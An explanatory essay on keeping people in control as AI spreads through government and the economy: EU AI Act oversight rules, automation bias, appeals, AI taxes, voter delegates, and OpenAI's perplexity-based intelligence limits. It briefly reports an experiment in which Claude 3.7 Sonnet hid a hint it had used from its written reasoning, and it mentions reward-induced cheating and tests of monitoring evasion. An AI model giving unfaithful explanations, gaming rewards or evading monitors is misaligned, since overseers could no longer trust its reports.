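Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can supervise them. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, overrule it, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, known as automation bias. High-risk systems include some that control access to essential public services, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

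These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, credit and law enforcement. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), although separate rules cover systems that public authorities use.

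The delay is some evidence that competition weakens such laws. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that its supporters spoke of protecting Europe's competitiveness, and concludes that the EU only bought time. But the official reasons were that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready on time. Article 22 may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the data protection law to make automated decisions easier to justify when they concern contracts. The amendments were still under negotiation in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

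Within the EU, the AI Act partly protects careful companies from careless rivals, since anyone who sells a high-risk system must meet the same requirements. But it exempts military, defence and national security uses, where governments have most reason to fear falling behind.

### What reviewers miss

All these rules rely on the people who check a machine to catch its mistakes. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch the gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. Students without the computer responded correctly to 97% of events. Those with it responded to 59% of the events for which it gave no prompt. When the computer recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

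Wrong advice from a machine can mislead professionals too. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of scans correctly when the supposed AI rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

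Automation bias isn't universal. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran experiments in the Netherlands on decisions like those officials make, and did not find that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice. Part of the problem may be that people defer to any confident adviser, which would still be a concern if one algorithm handled every case in the country.

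Officials who review a program's decisions can also introduce mistakes. Suppose a program decides 10,000 housing claims and gets 500 wrong. The officials correct 200 of those but wrongly change 4% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 380 errors. The office ends up with 680 wrong decisions instead of 500.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot provide the required oversight. He argued that the policies also do harm by legitimising systems that governments should not have adopted. An agency can answer critics of a flawed program by pointing to the official who has the last word, and when the program harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

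Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its staff can supervise it as planned. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. This is a better rule than requiring a signature, because somebody can test whether supervision works. Airports already test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays. A housing office could add drafts with known errors to its officials' queue and publish how many they caught.

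Proper supervision is a large, permanent expense. If officials spend ten minutes on each of 20,000 decisions a week, the office needs about 90 full-time reviewers. At one minute each, it needs nine. In both cases the office can truthfully say that a person reviews every decision, so a council that wants to save money will be tempted by the cheaper option. Competition is likely to leave oversight rules in place but make them much less effective, unless the law also sets a standard for how many errors reviewers must catch.

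### Explanations and appeals

Another approach is to let people help check the automated decisions that affect them. European data protection law entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who had failed an automated credit check for a phone contract costing €10 a month. It said that the company must explain in understandable terms how it used the customer's data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. The company could, for example, describe how different data would have changed the result. If it claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh that secrecy against the customer's right to know.

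The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision. This is more useful to a tenant whose income the system recorded wrongly than to one who thinks the rule itself is unfair. As Pamuk objects, people may learn how to satisfy a system without being able to question it.

A fluent explanation may also be false. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. An office that asks a language model to explain a refusal could therefore send the tenant convincing reasons that had little to do with the result.

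Appeals correct mistakes. In Britain, about two-thirds of claimants who take a disability benefit decision to a tribunal win. But most people never appeal. If a program wrongly refuses 1,000 tenants, and only 100 of them appeal and 70 win, 930 mistakes remain. Australia's Robodebt scheme continued in this way while a tribunal cancelled individual debts.

Because a program, unlike human officials, applies the same rule to everyone, the office can search its records for every case with the same fault. A law could require this search after each successful appeal, and require the office to stop the program until the search was done. The 70 successful appeals would then lead the office to correct the other 930 cases. This would cost the office money only when its program was wrong, so the requirement should survive competition better than one to review every case by hand.

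AI may also put pressure on appeals, because many more people will appeal once a chatbot can write an appeal in seconds. Tribunals with long queues will want machines to decide those appeals too, and the right to appeal a machine's decision would then only be a right to have another machine check it.

### Taxing AI and owning it

None of these legal rights gives people the economic importance that Kulveit and colleagues think has protected them. Taxes and shared ownership are meant to replace some of the income and influence that people would lose with their jobs.

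The token tax in *Position* is the most detailed recent proposal. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and AI companies commonly charge by the number of tokens their models read and write. The tax would be a percentage of that charge. At a rate of 10%, the AI company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 worth of tokens a customer used.

The government of the country where the customer lives would collect the money, wherever the computers were. An AI company could not avoid the tax by moving its data centre to a tax haven, and countries with no AI companies of their own would get a share. Cloud companies, which rent out the computers, would check the number of tokens in up to three stages:

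1. They compare what the AI company reports with independent records of use.
2. If that fails, they charge a standard amount for the type of model, much as Norway sets standard prices when it taxes oil.
3. As a last resort, auditors examine the inside of the system.

*Position* concedes that nobody has yet worked out how to do the first two reliably. Companies can count the same text in several ways or hide some of the tokens a model uses while reasoning. A company that runs a free model on its own computers has no token bill, so a government might need an international register of advanced chips to find it.

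A more basic weakness is that the proposal taxes only final customers and exempts AI that businesses buy to do their work, to avoid discouraging investment. An accountancy firm that replaced its staff with AI would apparently pay no tax on the AI's tokens, although the paper's case for taxing AI rests partly on removing the incentive to replace workers. The revenue might also be small at first. If 100 million people each spent $20 a month on AI, a 10% tax would raise $2.4 billion a year, or about 0.05% of what the American federal government collects. The tax would raise substantial revenue only if households spent far more on AI, which is roughly when *Position* would introduce it.

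Foreign governments could also stop it. *Position* notes that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services. In June 2025 Canada dropped such a tax after President Trump broke off trade talks. The paper suggests that a group of countries, perhaps led by the EU, would be harder to bully than one alone.

Wider ownership would give people a share of the profits instead of a government payment. Alaska has come close to this since 1982. It pays each resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund it built with oil money. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on total employment, though more people worked part-time. An AI fund could similarly buy shares in AI companies and pay out some of the returns.

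The objection to both measures is that they would make people more dependent on the state at a time when it needed them less. Alaska's experience supports this objection. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, faced a budget deficit and vetoed about half the money for the dividend, cutting it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022 per person. The state's supreme court ruled that residents had no right to the rest. But Alaska still pays a dividend more than 40 years after the first one because voters like it, and they can defend it as long as their votes count.

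If people owned the shares themselves, a government would have to confiscate property to take them away. That would alarm rich investors too, so ordinary owners would have powerful allies. Governments would still have to stop people from losing their shares early. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a few buyers ended up with control of valuable firms. Davidson suggests letting people spend only the returns, which would prevent such sales.

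Ownership should also survive international competition better than the tax. A fund that buys shares worldwide doesn't slow companies at home, and it profits even if foreign companies win. But it protects people's income more than their influence. Fund managers would probably cast the votes that came with the shares, and a family with a comfortable dividend might have no more say in housing policy than before.

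### A delegate for every voter

People might keep more influence if AI worked for them in politics. The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed giving each citizen a software delegate. As the philosopher Ted Lechterman describes the idea in Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026), citizens would program their delegates with their political preferences. The delegates would negotiate with one another, settle disagreements and write laws, so nobody would need politicians as middlemen.

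Hidalgo's proposal has an advantage over most remedies because it helps citizens act faster without requiring machines to slow down. A tenant without time to read a 300-page housing bill could send a software delegate that has read it. A country governed this way would not necessarily fall behind one that had handed lawmaking to a central machine.

A delegate could misread the person it represents. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict people's views on three employment policies from a 45-minute interview on the same subjects. On average, it correctly predicted whether they were in favour 82% of the time. If delegates made mistakes at random, the mistakes would partly cancel out across a whole country. Suppose 54% of voters support a rent cap and delegates misread 18% of people on each side. The cap would still get about 53% of the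 vote. But if delegates misread 18% of its supporters and only 5% of its opponents, it would get about 47% and fail despite having majority support. A slight political leaning in one widely used model could have this effect.

Lechterman objects that the experts who design the delegates would become kingmakers. Voters would probably have to elect or approve those experts, which would bring back the representatives that Hidalgo wanted to remove. Delegates could also be unequal. When Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had AI agents haggle over consumer goods in 2025, people with weaker agents got worse deals. Landlords who could afford better delegates than their tenants would have an advantage in every law the delegates wrote. The government could help by providing everyone with equally good delegates, but it would then be supplying the software meant to check its own power.

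### Deliberation with thousands of people

Other tools leave the decision to people and help large numbers of them discuss it. Polis, an online system, asks people to vote on one another's statements. It groups those who vote alike and highlights statements that win support across the groups. Taiwan's government used Polis in 2015 to discuss rules for Uber, and ministers then wrote rules that drew on the points of agreement.

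The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024, uses a language model to write statements meant to express a small group's common ground. Each member gives an opinion. The model drafts several statements, predicts how each member would rank them and offers the one with the widest appeal. The members criticise it, and the model revises it. In experiments with British participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided.

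Even when people agree on a statement, someone has to act on it, and those who lose need a reason to accept the decision. Fulay and colleagues tested whether AI could help people accept decisions they had voted against. They recruited 181 Americans through Prolific, asked them to vote on proposals such as a $30 minimum wage, and then told everyone that the decision had gone against them. Some participants first explored a chart of other people's views, where they could click on a person, read a short life story and hear that person talk about relevant experiences. Some had also given an interview to an AI system beforehand.

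Among people who had not given an interview, the chart raised trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. It raised their willingness to abide by the decision by only 0.34, which could be chance (p = 0.06). The interview made people feel more heard but had little effect on most other measures. It also seemed to weaken the chart's effect on trust, which was only about 0.18 among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had invested more in the process may have been more resentful when they lost.

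The decisions in the experiment were not real, and the researchers had chosen which people appeared on each chart so that most seemed to disagree with the participant. The chart made participants on the losing side trust a result that had been fixed in advance. One participant who hadn't seen the chart said, correctly, that the process was rigged. A government could use the same tool to make an honest decision easier to accept or to disguise a dishonest one, so outsiders would need to be able to check the votes behind the chart.

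The use of AI also makes some people less willing to take part in public deliberation. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) described tasks such as summarising arguments or checking facts to 1,850 Germans, who were told at random that either people or AI would do them. Of those told that people would do the tasks, 47% were willing to take part, compared with 40% of those told that AI would. The share who expected a good discussion was also lower with AI, at 48% compared with 57%. Among those who had at least once shown no interest in taking part, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason.

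These people only read descriptions, and some might change their minds after trying a good system. But people who see AI as risky were put off most. Suppose a city invites equal numbers of AI enthusiasts and sceptics to an AI-run debate about automating its housing office, and half the enthusiasts but only 30% of the sceptics accept. Sceptics would make up 37.5% of the meeting, so the result could be more favourable to automation than the city's residents are. Offering human moderators to those who want them would reduce the problem.

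Public deliberation costs little compared with running a government, so competition is unlikely to eliminate it. The greater danger is that no one has to act on the results. A city could hold a good online debate every month while its program kept setting rents regardless of what people said.

### Forbidding some kinds of delegation

A legislature could forbid machines to make certain decisions. The EU's AI Act already bans nine practices, including social scoring and some predictions of whether a particular person will commit a crime. Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the bans target uses that the EU considers harmful in themselves, so they don't stop a government from handing harmless-looking decisions to machines until people have little left to decide.

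A ban aimed at gradual disempowerment would do most good if it applied to changing the rules rather than to deciding individual cases. An office may decide 20,000 claims a week, but a council changes the rules for them only a few times a year. Requiring elected councillors to vote on every change would therefore add little work, and a city that did so would hardly fall behind its neighbours. Councillors could still approve whatever the machine proposed, so the city would also need staff who could draft an alternative without it.

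Countries can also agree on bans when each fears what the other's machines might do. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much, since leaders already have strong reasons to keep that decision. Keeping people in control of choosing ordinary military targets is harder, because an army that makes officers examine every target will be slower than one that doesn't. Maven's use in Iran shows how little time officers may have to examine a target before formally approving it.

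Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more money or power a limit makes people give up, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts such limits alone may fall behind countries whose citizens have less influence. Stopgaps could still help if researchers used the extra time to find out how institutions full of AI systems could go on serving people.

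### A limit on how intelligent AI may become

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November 2026, proposes that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. It argues that even a perfectly aligned AI system could be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

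They suggest measuring intelligence mainly by perplexity, an idea OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives the actual next three words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time.

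Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's figures, but points out that the measure covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, to teach it to write code or solve scientific problems. This training can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss, the logarithm of its perplexity.

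The problem is clear from figures for OpenAI's older models in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). The capability score comes from Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI developed:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, OpenAI would have had to hold back GPT-4.5 but could have released the much more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, which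 makes their scores hard to compare.

Kaplan would combine several measures: tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and figures on how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, and each company would wait before using its newest model to build the next one. This combination would be harder to cheat than a single number, but also harder to agree on, because each company could dispute every part.

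OpenAI's plan leaves many details open. Pachocki did not say what milestone developers would have to reach, how anyone would measure it or who would check, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Altman called the limits a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot", in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces. He and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should exceed people, but they don't explain how it would decide. Rival companies that agreed among themselves to hold back their products might break competition law, so governments would probably have to take part.

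Competition is the plan's greatest difficulty, as it was for the ten states deciding whether to delegate. OpenAI reports that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often does not know whether other companies follow comparable standards. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR was then documenting how much Anthropic's own research had sped up. Amodei's call may still be sincere, since a company that slows down alone mostly helps its rivals. An agreement is possible because there are few leading companies, but it would have to include Chinese developers to last.

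A limit on AI's intelligence, if it held, would help people remain able to understand and check the machines that advise them. It would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, because employers and governments can replace people with AI that is no more intelligent than they are, as long as it is cheaper. For example, a rule that kept AI at the level of a very good housing officer would still let a city replace all its housing officers. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz complains that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan", though he welcomes the growing opposition to handing the future over to AI.
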